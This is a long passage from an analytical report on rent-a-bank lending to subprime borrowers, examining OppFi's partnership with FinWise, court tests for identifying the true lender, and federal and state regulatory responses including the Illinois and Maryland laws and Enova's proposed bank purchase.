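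Partnerships between online lenders and banks sent an average of 72 offers per 10,000 people with credit scores. They sent 44 more per 10,000 in states with low interest-rate ceilings, where the cap constrains other lenders, than in states with high ones. The difference was largest for subprime consumers, those scoring 660 or below. Compared with people with the best scores in high-ceiling states, subprime consumers received 48 more partnership offers per 10,000 in low-ceiling states and 20 fewer in high-ceiling states. Mainstream banks sent offers mostly to people with the best scores, whatever the state's ceiling.

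Arkansas and Iowa help show that the bank's exemption drives this pattern. Arkansas's constitution caps rates at 17%, and Elliehausen and Hannon found that near-prime consumers there (scores of 661 to 719) received 81 partnership offers each over the decade, compared with 21 in other low-ceiling states. Iowa also has a low ceiling but has opted out of rate exportation, and partnerships made up a much smaller share of its loan mail.

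The study measures offers, though, and only about one in ten offers at LendingClub and Prosper led to a loan. It also provides little evidence about loans at 160%, because 96% of the partnership offers came from WebBank and Cross River, mostly for lenders much cheaper than OppFi. Even in Arkansas, 81% of LendingClub's loans and 64% of Prosper's from 2014 to 2017 were within the 17% cap.

Expensive loans reach borrowers even in states that cap interest rates. Oregon counted more than 31,000 loans above its cap, worth at least $61 million, or roughly $2,000 each. This shows that people will take such loans when they can get them, and that a cap does little against a lender that can use a bank's exemption.

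Research on rate caps supports the industry on one point. Miller and Zywicki (2026), two academics who oppose the caps, told federal regulators about a study that found subprime loans fell by 38% under Illinois's cap, rather than American Banker's 44%, and that the average subprime loan grew by 35%. They also cited a 2025 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which found that usury caps reduced riskier borrowers' debt by 16.9% and their number of accounts by 20%, but did not reduce late payments. If expensive loans were a major cause of missed payments, the caps should have made missed payments less common. However, this finding does not show that losing the loans did any harm.

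### Testing the price and the supervision

Critics say losses on this scale prove the loans are unaffordable, and OppFi says they justify the price. NCLC puts OppFi's charge-offs, the debts it writes off, above 55%, while OppFi (2026), in an August letter to federal bank regulators, put them at 20% to 25%. Both can be right because OppFi divides the dollars it writes off by the dollars it lends, while NCLC's figure is an annual rate, measured against the average amount outstanding. OppFi's loans last about four months on average, so a 20% loss over the life of a loan equals roughly 60% a year.

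By a rough calculation from these numbers, a lender charging 36% would lose money on the same borrowers even before paying for marketing. Over four months, $1,000 earns about $120 at 36% and $533 at 160%, while losses of 20% to 25% come to $200 to $250. A lender would need a rate of 60% to 75% just to cover the defaults. Profit explains less than half of the gap between that rate and 160%. OppFi expects adjusted net income of $115 million to $120 million in 2026 on revenue of $600 million to $610 million, or about 19%. Giving up all of that profit would lower a 160% rate only to about 130%. Most of the rest presumably goes to marketing, staff and interest on borrowed money.

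OppFi is therefore probably right that it could not lend to the same people at 36%, but that does not mean they are better off with the loan. The loss rate also depends on the interest rate, because the monthly payment at 160% is 71% higher than at 36%, and some people who could manage $100 a month will default at $172. OppFi says its reports to the credit bureaus help customers build a credit history, but they also damage the credit of those who default. The California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation put the default rate at over 37% in 2021.

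OppFi also relies on supervision, since examiners oversee FinWise and FinWise audits OppFi. But examiners concerned with a bank's soundness look for losses that could make the bank fail, and FinWise passes 95% of the losses on these loans to OppFi. The programme can therefore be safe for the bank while a fifth or more of the money lent is never repaid. Examiners can also check disclosures, advertising and complaints, but Utah has no interest-rate cap for them to enforce.

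OppFi's own case for buying a bank weakens this defence. The company told the regulators that the purchase would bring its lending "wholly within the federal regulatory perimeter" and make it easier to hold the company accountable. This is a reasonable argument for a charter, but it implies that part of the business is currently outside that perimeter.

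## How courts decide who the true lender is

Courts have long refused to let a lender escape a usury cap by relabelling a transaction. In *Anderson v. Lee* (1951), a California appeals court wrote, "It is the substance, not the form, that is controlling." The principle is over 200 years old, according to NCLC's *Tenth Circuit Limits Rent-a-Bank Schemes*, which treats the true-lender doctrine as one application of it.

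In *Janisse*, the 1957 California case, the Winston Investment Company disguised both the interest and the lender. It agreed to lend $3,055, but the borrowers' note was for $4,700 and payable to a Mr. Gudmundsen, who had put up no money. Winston then posed as the buyer of the note. The extra $1,645 was interest, equal to more than half the sum lent.

A rent-a-bank contract states its rate openly and names as lender a real bank, which pays out the money. The parties dispute only who the lender is, and judges disagree about how far the old principle applies here. Some accept the bank named in the contract as the lender. Others look for the party with most of the loan's risk and profit, or weigh the whole arrangement.

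### The bank named on the contract

*Krispin*, the department store case from 2000, is the main appellate authority for accepting the named bank as the lender. The store's bank had agreed in advance to sell all the receivables to the store, but the Eighth Circuit still held that federal law displaced the customers' state usury claims. Hannon quotes the judges' view that it made sense "to look to the originating entity".

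Two federal trial courts in California went further, in *Beechum v. Navient Solutions* (2016) and *Sims v. Opportunity Financial* (2021). They held that a judge may look only at the face of the transaction when deciding whether a loan is exempt from California's interest-rate cap, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Court Applies Substance Over Form, Allows True Lender Claim to Proceed* (2022). In *Sims*, which concerned OppFi's loans through FinWise, the borrower therefore lost without any inquiry into how the two companies divided the work. California's constitution exempts banks as a class, so on this view a judge needs to know only whether the named lender is a bank.

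This rule appeals to investors because anyone can apply it by reading the contract. But a judge in *Janisse* who looked only at the loan documents would have seen a lawful note that Winston later bought at a discount. Defenders of the rule can answer that Gudmundsen was not a bank, so naming him as the lender conferred no exemption. That holds only if a bank named as lender deserves more trust than an individual, even when the bank does just as little to make the loan.

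### The predominant economic interest

A court using this test treats the party that takes most of a loan's risk and profit as the lender. The leading case concerns CashCall, a California company owned by J. Paul Reddam. First Bank & Trust of Milbank, South Dakota, made unsecured loans to 292 West Virginians at 59% to 96% interest, and CashCall bought them within days. According to Goodwin's *West Virginia Reaches $13 Million Settlement With Payday Lender* (2015), 212 of the borrowers defaulted.

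West Virginia's attorney general began investigating CashCall in 2007 after many complaints. CashCall responded to his subpoena by saying it was only the bank's "marketing agent", not the lender, as the trial court recorded in *West Virginia v. CashCall*. It then moved the case to federal court, arguing that section 27, the federal statute that lets state banks export their rates, displaced the state's claims. The federal judge sent the case back to state court because the claims did not involve section 27, according to JD Supra's *True Lender Issues Cloud the Future of Marketplace Lending*.

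The West Virginia trial court found that CashCall had the predominant economic interest in the loans and was the de facto lender. The state's Supreme Court of Appeals affirmed in *CashCall, Inc. v. Morrisey* in May 2014, leaving CashCall to pay $14 million in penalties and restitution. CashCall settled for $13 million the next year.

CashCall's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2015) asked the U.S. Supreme Court whether a state may apply its interest-rate cap to a loan that a bank underwrote and originated, merely because a nonbank later acquires most of the economic interest. The South Dakota Bankers' *Amicus Brief* (2015) supported CashCall. It conceded that section 27 does not specifically address nonbanks, but argued that the true-lender test was an obstacle to what Congress wanted. The Court declined to hear the case in May 2015, without ruling on the merits. According to NCLC, lower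 courts have generally rejected the preemption argument.

### Tribal lending

CashCall also lent through a company with tribal connections instead of a bank. Native American tribes are sovereign and state law applies to them only partly, so some lenders work through a tribal company and write into the contract that tribal law governs the loan. CashCall's partner, Western Sky Financial, had a weak claim to being a tribal company. A tribal member formed it and ran it on tribal land, but the tribe neither owned nor operated it, according to Public Citizen's *CFPB Wins A Round Against CashCall*. Western Sky made loans by phone and internet to people in states where the terms were illegal. CashCall supplied the money, bought the loans soon afterwards and collected the payments.

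The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued CashCall. In August 2016 a federal judge in California found that the programme put "the entire monetary burden and risk" on CashCall, including the cost of defending lawsuits. He concluded that CashCall had the predominant economic interest and was the true lender, according to Hudson Cook's *California Federal District Court Adopts Predominant Economic Interest Test*.

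The finding mattered because the contract specified tribal law. Courts usually honour such a clause, but may disregard it if the chosen jurisdiction has no substantial relationship to the deal. With CashCall as the real lender, the tribe had no such relationship, so the law of the borrowers' states applied. Many of the loans were void or uncollectible under those laws. According to Mayer Brown's (2022) summary of the ruling, CashCall deceived borrowers by collecting on these loans, because its conduct created the "net impression" that they were enforceable.

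In *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. CashCall, Inc.* (2022), the Ninth Circuit upheld CashCall's liability without adopting the test. Asked how the case might differ if Western Sky had been a bank, the judges replied that they "need not employ the concept of a 'true lender'", according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Ninth Circuit Rejects CashCall's Challenge to CFPB's Constitutionality* (2022). They found the economic reality enough to show that the tribe had no substantial relationship to the loans. The court described Western Sky as "little more than a shell for CashCall's operations", according to the law firm Severson.

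The ruling is therefore a limited guide to bank partnerships. Western Sky lent CashCall's money and had no federal right to export a home state's interest rate, whereas FinWise lends its own money and has that right.

Enforcement was also slow. The Ninth Circuit did not affirm a $134.1 million restitution order against CashCall until January 2025 (Varona, 2025, *CashCall Still On Hook For $134M To CFPB, 9th Circ. Rules*). CashCall filed for bankruptcy in July 2026, facing judgments of more than $400 million (Law360, *Subprime Lender CashCall Hits Ch. 11 With Over $400M In Debt*). In September a federal judge rejected its latest attempt to escape the CFPB's $157 million judgment, calling it an "ill-conceived tactic". Borrowers who won on the law could still recover only part of what CashCall owes them.

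### Weighing the whole arrangement

Many courts treat economic interest as one factor among several. NCLC's list of evidence that the nonbank is the true lender also covers who:

- designs and brands the loan, or controls its terms
- markets the loan and processes applications
- writes the underwriting criteria or approves borrowers
- provides the ultimate funding, or pays the bank's expenses
- services the loan and manages collections

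The boundary between this approach and the economic test is unclear. Hannon describes the 2016 CashCall ruling as based on the totality of the circumstances, while Hudson Cook reads it as adopting the predominant economic interest test. Judges have used "de facto lender", "true lender" and "predominant economic interest" almost interchangeably.

Because the factors are questions of fact, NCLC argues that borrowers should get extensive access to the companies' documents and should not lose before trial. In *Pennsylvania v. Think Finance* (2016), a federal judge let the state's usury suit proceed because the state had alleged enough to suggest that the nonbank was the true lender. A lender that cannot get a case dismissed has more reason to settle, even if it might win.

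Some state laws apply regardless of who the lender is. Maryland restricts companies from helping consumers obtain loans above its rate limits, and in 2016 its highest court held CashCall liable under that law for arranging loans through its bank programme.

### *Opportunity Financial v. Hewlett*

OppFi's dispute with California's financial regulator has produced the most detailed recent ruling. OppFi sued in March 2022, after the regulator threatened to enforce the state's 36% cap against it. The regulator countersued in April, alleging that FinWise was a "straw lender" and that OppFi was the true lender because it did the marketing, underwriting and servicing and took nearly all the profit. The regulator asked the court to stop the lending, order restitution for borrowers and impose penalties.

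The case began well for the state in 2022, when the court looked to the substance of the deal and refused to rule at the outset that FinWise was the lender. The court did not discuss *Sims*, in which a federal judge had rejected much the same claim against the same programme. But in October 2023 it denied the regulator's request to stop the lending while the case continued. By then it had narrowed the issue to whether the partnership was "a mere sham and subterfuge to cover up a usurious transaction".

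After two more years of evidence-gathering, Judge Gary Roberts of the Los Angeles County Superior Court announced a tentative ruling for OppFi in February 2026 and made it final on 19 May. He applied *Janisse* and compared FinWise with Gudmundsen, who had put up no money, never stood to gain or lose, and joined after Winston had agreed the terms. FinWise approved the lending criteria and each loan, funded every loan from its own accounts, carried the whole risk until the sale, and kept a stake afterwards, along with its fees. The *Janisse* note also included a hidden charge, whereas nothing was hidden in OppFi's notes.

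The regulator called FinWise's approvals a rubber stamp. But the bank's former chief risk officer testified that its software rejected applications that didn't meet the criteria and queued them for staff review. The regulator also pointed out that OppFi owned the scoring model. Roberts answered that banks routinely use FICO scores without making the company that owns FICO the lender.

That analogy is incomplete because FICO's owner does not also find the borrower, collect the payments and buy 95% of the debt. Roberts considered the receivables, the title, the collateral account, the scoring model and the brand separately, and found that none of them made FinWise a dummy. A court weighing the whole arrangement would consider their combined effect.

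The pre-arranged sale may give the regulator its best argument on appeal. Roberts relied on the valid-when-made rule, under which selling a lawful loan does not make it unlawful, and warned that a contrary reading of state law might obstruct the purposes of Congress. The South Dakota bankers had made a similar argument in 2015. But an agreement to sell nearly all of a loan within days can also be evidence of who the lender was from the start, and the FDIC left the true-lender question open in its rule. The regulator weakened its position by not responding at this stage to OppFi's argument from the federal rule.

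The decision also matters less for other cases because the regulator's lawyer conceded at the January hearing that the state would lose if the loans were valid at inception under *Janisse*. Roberts then applied the framework the regulator had proposed, so he did not need to decide whether OppFi held the predominant economic interest. PYMNTS's *OppFi Ruling Gives Bank-FinTech Partnerships a Win but Not Final Clarity* therefore treats the wider argument about economic substance as unresolved.

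Roberts also left three of OppFi's arguments undecided. OppFi argued that California's exemption for banks covers the loans whatever OppFi's role, and that it is not a "finance lender" under the statute because it did not fund the loans. It also argued that the true-lender doctrine was an "underground regulation", which the agency had adopted without the public notice and comment that state law requires. Roberts dismissed this last claim as moot, so OppFi could raise it again.

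A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, although Business Law Today's *California Court Finalizes Summary Judgment in Favor of OppFi* calls this ruling precedent-setting. The regulator appealed on 21 July 2026 to the Second Appellate District of the California Court of Appeal. Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog on consumer finance law, expects the appeal to raise the questions of whether California has a true-lender doctrine without a statute and whether the sale of 95% of a loan matters. A published appellate opinion would carry much more weight than Roberts's decision.

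### The same loan under each approach

If a borrower in a state with a 36% rate cap takes the $1,000 OppFi loan at 160%, and OppFi buys 95% of the receivable two days later, the result depends on which approach the court uses.

| Approach | Deciding evidence | Lender | Most interest the borrower can owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name on the contract | The note names FinWise | FinWise | $1,058 |
| Predominant economic interest | OppFi takes $1,005 of the interest and 95% of any loss | OppFi | $206 |
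| Whole arrangement, comparing each party's share of the work and risk | OppFi markets, scores and services the loan, while FinWise approves it | Probably OppFi | $206 |
| Whole arrangement, looking only for a sham (*Hewlett*) | FinWise uses its own money and can refuse a loan | FinWise | $1,058 |

Some states would treat OppFi more harshly than the table suggests, because they void an illegal loan altogether.

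Part of the disagreement is about when to measure the economic interest. FinWise holds all of it when it pays out the money and 5% two days later. A judge who measures at origination, as lenders prefer, will always find that the bank is the true lender. But by the time the borrower signs, OppFi has already promised to buy the other 95%, so FinWise expects from the start to keep only 5%. The economic test can identify OppFi as the true lender only if the court counts that promise.

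The other main question is whether FinWise's veto over the lending criteria counts as control. A judge who thinks it does will name FinWise the true lender, while one who looks at which company runs the business will name OppFi.

### How lenders can restructure to pass each test

The first test is easy to pass, because the bank only has to appear on the note. In the tribal version, the lender adds a clause choosing tribal law.

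The economic test is more expensive to satisfy. If FinWise kept 51% of the receivable, it would collect about $540 of the $1,058 in interest and OppFi about $518. FinWise would then have $510 tied up in each loan instead of $50, so the same money would fund only about a tenth as many loans. It would also bear about half of the losses, which a small bank might not want when examiners are watching its soundness.

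OppFi could try to recover its share through fees. If FinWise paid it $400 per loan for marketing and servicing, the bank would still hold most of the receivable, but most of the money would again go to OppFi. A court would see this only if it counted the fees. The parties could also split the receivable among several unrelated investors, so that none held more than the bank did. The court would then have to decide whether to add the investors' shares together.

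A bank can supervise its partner more closely to satisfy a court that weighs the whole arrangement. FinWise already has dozens of employees who deal with OppFi, and it documents its approvals on standard forms. Consumer Finance Monitor described the tentative ruling in *Hewlett* as a "roadmap" for companies setting up such partnerships. FinWise and OppFi have also amended their contract so that FinWise keeps a share of the receivable, which OppFi could at first buy in full.

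Hannon regards this kind of adjustment as a success for the doctrine. A bank that takes on real duties and keeps some of the risk has a reason to care whether borrowers repay, which was also an aim of the banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. This is a fair defence if the doctrine is meant to encourage careful lending, but a poor one if it is meant to enforce a usury cap, because the borrower still pays 160% interest.

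### Levitin's alternative and the industry's reply

Levitin blames the confusion on rules that assume one company handles the whole loan. FinWise and OppFi each do part of what a lender used to do, so a judge cannot tell from the facts alone which one is "the" lender. Judges choose the part they consider most important and reach different conclusions, an outcome Levitin calls an "unpredictable doctrinal muddle".

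Under his proposal, courts would mostly not need to identify a single lender. They would presume that the privileges of a bank charter do not extend beyond the bank. OppFi holds 95% of the $1,000 loan and has no charter, so the state's cap would presumptively limit what it could collect. FinWise's audits and approval forms would not help OppFi much, because they do not make OppFi a bank.

The presumption alone would not cover a deal that used a derivative instead of a sale, so Levitin would add an anti-evasion principle under which a court would look at the contract's substance and treat it like a sale. This would bring back some uncertainty because banks also use derivatives for ordinary hedging, and judges would have to decide how much risk a bank can transfer before it has in effect sold the loan.

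The 2020 federal rules are a larger obstacle because they let the buyer of a loan keep charging the bank's rate. A court could adopt Levitin's presumption for loan sales only by rejecting the agencies' reading of the banking statutes. *Loper Bright* made that easier, but a court is far from certain to do it. If courts don't, Congress or the agencies would have to act.

Lenders object to the true-lender doctrine because they cannot tell in advance whether a loan is lawful. In *Hewlett*, OppFi called it a "vague and amorphous test" that left California's rate cap to the regulator's discretion and made the exemption for banks meaningless. It also said the legislature had acknowledged, when it passed the cap in 2019, that the cap would not reach nonbanks that partner with banks. As early as 1979, in *Strike v. Trans-West Discount Corp.*, a California appeals court said that denying the bank's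 rate to buyers of its loans "would be disastrous in terms of bank operations".

The complaint about uncertainty is fair, since OppFi litigated for four years to learn whether its California loans were legal, and the answer could still change on appeal. But investors could predict the result under either the industry's rule or Levitin's, so certainty is not a reason to prefer the industry's. Accepting the name on the contract, as the industry wants, would make nearly every partnership safe, while Levitin's firm presumption would make most 160% partnership loans unlawful in states with a 36% cap.

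The industry's argument therefore depends more on credit supply. Levitin's presumption would probably reduce lending to people with poor credit, as *Madden* and Illinois's cap did, but it is unclear whether those borrowers would be worse off. A true-lender trial is unlikely to answer that question because it focuses on who made the loan.

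## What regulators and legislatures did about rent-a-bank lending

Regulators and legislatures can act against many lenders at once, while courts judge one lending programme at a time. California's litigation over OppFi's programme has lasted more than four years. Regulators and legislatures have ordered banks to stop rent-a-bank lending, written definitions of "lender" into law, penalised nonbanks for arranging loans, and negotiated terms on which a partnership may continue. Lenders have usually adapted by changing their bank, their product or their contract.

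### Pressure on the bank

A bank regulator can act without deciding who the true lender is. The bank's name is on the loan, so its regulator can hold it responsible for how its partner runs the programme and order the bank to stop.

The OCC, which supervises national banks, acted against payday lenders. ACE Cash Express offered payday loans through Goleta National Bank of California in 18 states and the District of Columbia. In August 2002, 641 of the programme's customer files ended up in a dumpster in Portsmouth, Virginia. By October, ACE and Goleta had signed orders to end the programme by 1 January 2003 (OCC, 2002). ACE paid $250,000 and the bank paid $75,000. ACE's order also barred it from working for any national bank without the OCC's approval.

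Peoples National Bank of Paris, Texas, began lending through Advance America, a payday chain, in February 2001. The loans cost more than 400% a year. They equalled 120% of the bank's capital after three months and 240% six months later, according to the OCC's *Peoples National Bank to Pay $175,000 Civil Money Penalty* (2003). The bank had $102 million in assets in early 2003. It agreed to end the partnership, which was the last between a payday lender and a national bank. Ending these partnerships had taken the OCC four sets of enforcement actions over about a year.

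John Hawke, the Comptroller of the Currency, said a national bank's preemption privileges were "not a commodity that can be transferred for a fee". But the OCC's complaints against Peoples were about missing disclosures, poor records and weak control over its partner. The agency did not accuse the bank of charging too much, since a national bank in Texas could lawfully export its rate. Advance America's chief executive, Billy Webster, concluded that the OCC had decided, as a matter of policy, against all such partnerships. Hawke's public advice to payday lenders to "stay the hell away from national banks" suggests that Webster was right. But the OCC also had a real safety concern, because a small bank had let another company double its exposure in six months.

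Payday lenders moved to state-chartered banks, which can also export rates and are often supervised federally by the FDIC. Webster said several FDIC-regulated banks wanted the business and "we'll pick one", according to American Banker's *OCC Payday Purge Done; Lenders Eye State Banks*. The FDIC had just issued guidelines that allowed these partnerships. While the two agencies disagreed, the OCC's orders changed which banks took part but had little effect on borrowers' loans.

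In March 2005, the FDIC tightened its own policy, telling banks to develop procedures to avoid lending to anyone who had owed payday debt to any lender for more than three of the previous twelve months (FDIC, 2005). Payday lenders depended on repeat business. At the typical fee of $15 per $100, a borrower who renews a $300 two-week loan all year pays $1,170 in fees, while one who stops after three months pays about $270.

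The business shrank quickly after that. In February 2006 the FDIC warned Advance America's partner banks about alleged violations of law and unsafe practices, and the banks agreed to end the relationships without admitting liability, according to the FDIC's later agreement with Advance America (FDIC 2006). The agency did not accuse Advance America of wrongdoing. American Banker's *First of Del. Getting Out of Payday Lending* reports that First Bank of Delaware also left the business, although payday loans had brought in about three-fourths of its 2005 profits. County Bank, another Delaware lender, had withdrawn three months earlier after the FDIC issued a cease-and-desist order.

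State action contributed to the exit alongside the FDIC's warnings, at least in North Carolina. In December 2005 the state's banking commissioner ordered Advance America to stop lending there, and closing its stores in the state cost the company $2.7 million, according to American Banker's *Another S.D. Bank Quits Payday*. The commissioner had found that Advance America was the true lender. Three other chains that used banks in the state signed consent agreements in March 2006, according to a letter to the OCC published by the Center for Responsible Lending (2020).

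Bank partnerships for high-cost loans returned in the 2010s, mostly to offer instalment loans online. The FDIC's *Payday Lending Programs Revised Examination Guidance* (2005) was meant to stop banks from repeatedly giving short-term loans to people with longer-term needs. An online lender could instead offer those people a single one-year loan, which would keep them in debt all year without a second payday loan. The FDIC withdrew the guidance in February 2021.

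Examiners also had less to object to in the new partnerships. Goleta carried ACE's loans on its own books, whereas a bank such as FinWise passes most of its losses to its partner. Those losses can be large. In a July 2026 letter to the three federal bank regulators, state attorneys general put losses on loans made through rented state charters at more than 25 times those on bank credit cards.

Bank supervision was the fastest of these responses and ended whole programmes without a trial. It was also easy to reverse, because it depended on the policy of whoever ran the agency.

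### The OCC's true-lender rule

In October 2020 the OCC took a different approach, issuing a rule that treated a national bank as having made a loan if, on the date of origination, the loan agreement named the bank as lender or the bank funded the loan. If the agreement named one bank and another bank funded the loan, the named bank was the lender.

The OCC defended the rule mainly by arguing that it would provide certainty, since courts applying different tests had reached different results on similar loans. Under the rule, anyone could identify the lender from the contract or the source of the money. The OCC also argued that the rule would prevent a bank from denying responsibility for the loans, and that the agency would hold the bank responsible for lending standards and compliance with consumer law even after it sold them.

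Critics objected that the rule let a nonbank design a loan, find the borrower, buy the debt within days and still escape a usury cap by putting a national bank's name on the contract. Under the rule, none of the factors in the predominant economic interest test mattered. New York and other states sued in January 2021 to overturn it.

In 2003 the OCC treated Peoples as the lender on Advance America's loans and used the bank's responsibility for them to close the programme. Naming the bank as the lender can therefore protect borrowers if the bank's examiner is strict, but under a lenient examiner it removes the state's main enforcement tool without replacing it. The OCC's attitude changed between 2003 and 2020, so the states had good reason not to rely on it.

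Congress repealed the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it cancel a recent regulation by a simple majority in each house. The Senate voted 52 to 47 in May 2021 and the House 218 to 208 in June, and President Biden signed the resolution on 30 June. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form unless a later law authorises it.

The resolution cancelled the OCC's definition of the true lender without enacting another, so the question went back to the courts and their competing tests. It also left in place the OCC's separate valid-when-made rule. Fourteen attorneys general have since read more into the repeal, arguing in the New York Attorney General's office's *Request for Public Hearing on Enova International Application* (2026) that Congress had made clear that nonbanks may not evade usury laws through partnerships with national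 banks.

The true-lender rule never covered the state-chartered banks through which OppFi and Enova lend, so neither its adoption nor its repeal changed the law for loans made by FinWise, one of those banks.

### State laws that define the lender

States cannot order an out-of-state bank to lower its rates, but they can write their own definition of a lender and apply it to the nonbank. Georgia did so in 2004, when it made most high-rate loans of $3,000 or less a crime. The statute treated a company that claimed to be only a bank's agent as the lender if the company held the predominant economic interest in the revenue from the loans.

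Several out-of-state banks and their payday partners sued in *BankWest v. Baker*, arguing that section 27 displaced the Georgia law. A federal trial judge declined to block the law, and an Eleventh Circuit panel agreed, 2–1, in June 2005. The majority reasoned that the law limited what agents could earn but left banks free to lend at any rate, directly or through agents who took a smaller share.

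Georgia's law allowed banks to use agents as long as the agent did not take most of the revenue. The argument against this limit is that it also limits the bank in practice, because a small bank in South Dakota cannot lend to Georgians without local help. That argument has some force against a law that bars banks from using agents at all, but less against Georgia's, because it is hard to describe a loan as mainly the bank's business when the agent takes most of the revenue.

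The full Eleventh Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's decision. Before it could rule, the banks stopped payday lending under pressure from the FDIC. The court dismissed the case as moot in 2006 and set aside the trial judge's ruling too. Other states can therefore borrow the argument from *BankWest*, but the case is not binding precedent.

Illinois built on Georgia's idea in its Predatory Loan Prevention Act of 2021. The act caps consumer loans at 36%, and its anti-evasion section applies only when a loan exceeds that cap and a company claims to act as agent or service provider for an exempt party such as a bank. The company counts as the lender if it meets any of three tests. The table applies these tests to the terms of OppFi's programme with FinWise, as if the loan had gone to someone in Illinois.

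| Test in the Illinois act | What the company must do | OppFi's terms with FinWise |
|---|---|---|
| Economic interest | Hold or acquire, directly or indirectly, the predominant economic interest in the loan | Met, because an OppFi subsidiary buys 95% of the receivable |
| Marketing with a right to buy | Market, broker, arrange or facilitate the loan, and have a right, duty or first refusal to buy the loan or an interest in it | Met, because OppFi finds the borrower and has promised to buy |
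| Totality of the circumstances | Appear from all the facts to be the lender, in a transaction structured to evade the act | Probably met |

For the totality test, the act lists three facts that count against the company. The first is protecting the bank from the costs or risks of the loan, as OppFi's collateral account partly does. The second is predominantly designing, controlling or operating the programme. The third is acting as a bank's agent in Illinois while lending directly in other states, and OppFi lends in its own name elsewhere.

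If Illinois had only an economic test, FinWise could become the lender by keeping 51% of the receivable. The clause on marketing and buying prevents this, because OppFi would still be the lender if it marketed the loan and had a right to buy the other 49%. A derivative would not clearly help OppFi either, because the economic test covers indirect interests and the totality test counts any arrangement that protects the bank from risk. FinWise's approval of the lending criteria, which mattered so much to the judge in *Hewlett*, would not prevent a finding against OppFi under either of the first two tests.

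A bank could still lend to Illinois residents at 160% if it kept the loans and paid a marketing company an ordinary fee. But it would be risking its own money on borrowers who often default, which few small banks want to do. The act also does not restrict partnerships that lend at 36% or less, so it poses little risk to most of the cheaper online lenders.

A loan above the cap is void, and nobody may collect even the principal. Maine passed a similar anti-evasion law in 2021, New Mexico in 2022, Minnesota and Connecticut in 2023, and Washington in 2024. New Mexico lowered its cap from 175% to 36% at the same time.

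High-cost lenders have responded differently to the Illinois act. Enova (2026) told the Federal Reserve that its NetCredit brand lends directly in Illinois, without a partner bank and within the state's limit. According to Corey Fratus's complaint, OppFi arranged a loan for him at 159.56% in March 2024, three years after the act took effect. A clearer definition makes a case easier to win, but someone still has to bring it. OppFi's borrowers may end up in private arbitration, as one did in *Williams*, where a ruling sets no precedent. A state agency has signed no arbitration clause, so the act's effect depends heavily on how many cases Illinois brings.

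Lenders can also revive the federal argument from *BankWest*, now with support from the 2020 valid-when-made rules. A state would answer that those rules protect the buyer of a bank's loan, and that its own statute identifies loans the bank never really made.

### Liability for arranging the loan

Maryland avoids the true-lender question. Its Credit Services Businesses Act regulates companies that help consumers get credit, and forbids them to assist with any loan whose rate Maryland law would prohibit if federal law did not displace it. The state can therefore penalise the company that arranged a loan even if the bank made the loan at a lawful rate.

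CashCall had arranged more than 5,000 such loans in Maryland through out-of-state banks, and the state's financial regulator fined it $1,000 for each, about $5.65 million in total. CashCall argued that the act covered only companies that consumers pay for help with credit, and that its money came from the banks and the loans. It relied on an earlier Maryland case about a tax preparer that had helped customers get loans against their refunds.

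In 2016, Maryland's highest court rejected the comparison between CashCall and the tax preparer. The preparer mainly prepared tax returns, and the loans were incidental. CashCall was in business to get people loans that Maryland would otherwise prohibit, so it could not avoid the act by arranging to be paid indirectly.

This approach requires less proof than a true-lender suit. The state has to prove only that the company helped arrange the loan and that the rate exceeded the cap. It doesn't have to trace the cash flows or show that the bank's approval was a formality. CashCall also could not have protected itself by letting the bank keep a larger share of the loans, because that share doesn't matter under the act.

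A ban on arranging loans may cover too many businesses. A website that compares loan offers also helps people get credit, as does a shop whose customers pay with a bank's card. Maryland's law reduces this problem by covering only businesses that provide credit services for payment, and the court narrowed the law further by looking at the company's main purpose. A lender could also argue, as the banks did in Georgia, that a ban on arranging the loan interferes with the bank's federal right to make it. A broader ban would strengthen that argument.

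### Colorado's negotiated safe harbour

In 2017 Colorado's consumer credit regulator sued Avant, which lent through WebBank, and Marlette Funding, which lent through Cross River Bank, alleging that they had charged more than state law allowed. In June 2020 a state trial judge, following the reasoning of *Madden*, ruled that Marlette could not rely on the interest rate its bank was allowed to charge. Two months later the state settled with both companies and their banks.

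The settlement gave them a safe harbour, which means that Colorado would not challenge a loan that met certain conditions:

- The annual rate could not exceed 36%.
- The nonbank had to hold a Colorado lending licence and accept the state's supervision.
- The bank had to control the lending criteria and marketing, and oversee its partner.
- The loan documents had to identify the bank as the lender, and the bank had to fund the loans with its own money.
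- The bank had to limit how it passed on the economic interest in the loans.

The lenders could meet the last condition in several ways. One let the bank sell loans freely if it had not committed in advance to sell them. Others capped the share it could sell or promise to sell, with one cap set at 49%. The conditions combine the tests that courts use, so the bank must be named on the contract, do real work, and either keep much of the risk or remain free to keep it.

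In return, Colorado let bank partnerships charge up to 36% on larger consumer loans, 15 percentage points above its ordinary limit for licensed lenders without a bank. Avant and Marlette gave up rates above 36%, which neither depended on as OppFi does. The bargain was reasonable for mainstream online lending, where both sides valued certainty and the disputed loans were fairly cheap. OppFi, whose loans cost far more than 36%, could not have accepted it without abandoning its business model.

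A settlement also binds only those who sign it. Colorado's legislature went further in 2023 by opting out of the 1980 law that lets state banks charge borrowers in other states the interest rates allowed in the banks' home states.

### Buying a bank

Every response so far has relied on the bank being separate from the company behind the loan. Enova tried to end that separation in December 2025, when it agreed to buy Grasshopper, a national bank based in New York, for about $369 million. The combined company would have had $8.8 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Should high-cost lender Enova be allowed to buy a bank?* (2026).

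If the bank itself had made and kept the loans, courts would not have needed to decide who the true lender was. Illinois's anti-evasion tests would not have applied either, because they concern a company acting on behalf of an exempt bank, and Enova itself would have become the exempt party.

Even with Grasshopper's national charter, Enova would have faced New York's limit on interest rates while the bank was based there, because a national bank may charge only what its home state allows. The New York Attorney General's office pointed out that Enova therefore planned to move the bank's headquarters to Utah. The federal charter alone provides little of the advantage, since Enova also needed Utah's law.

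Enova told the Federal Reserve that it would put NetCredit, whose loans cost up to 99.99% a year, inside the bank and keep CashNetUSA, whose instalment loans cost between 222% and 579%, outside it. It argued that cheap deposits and a single federal legal framework would help it serve customers whom other banks neglect. Consumer groups asked the Fed to make excluding CashNetUSA a permanent condition, since nothing in the application stopped Enova from moving the business into the bank later.

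Senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Van Hollen warned that once Enova owned a national bank, it could rent out the bank's charter by acting as the partner bank for other high-cost lenders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Warren, Van Hollen Tell Regulators to Nix Enova's Bank Purchase*.

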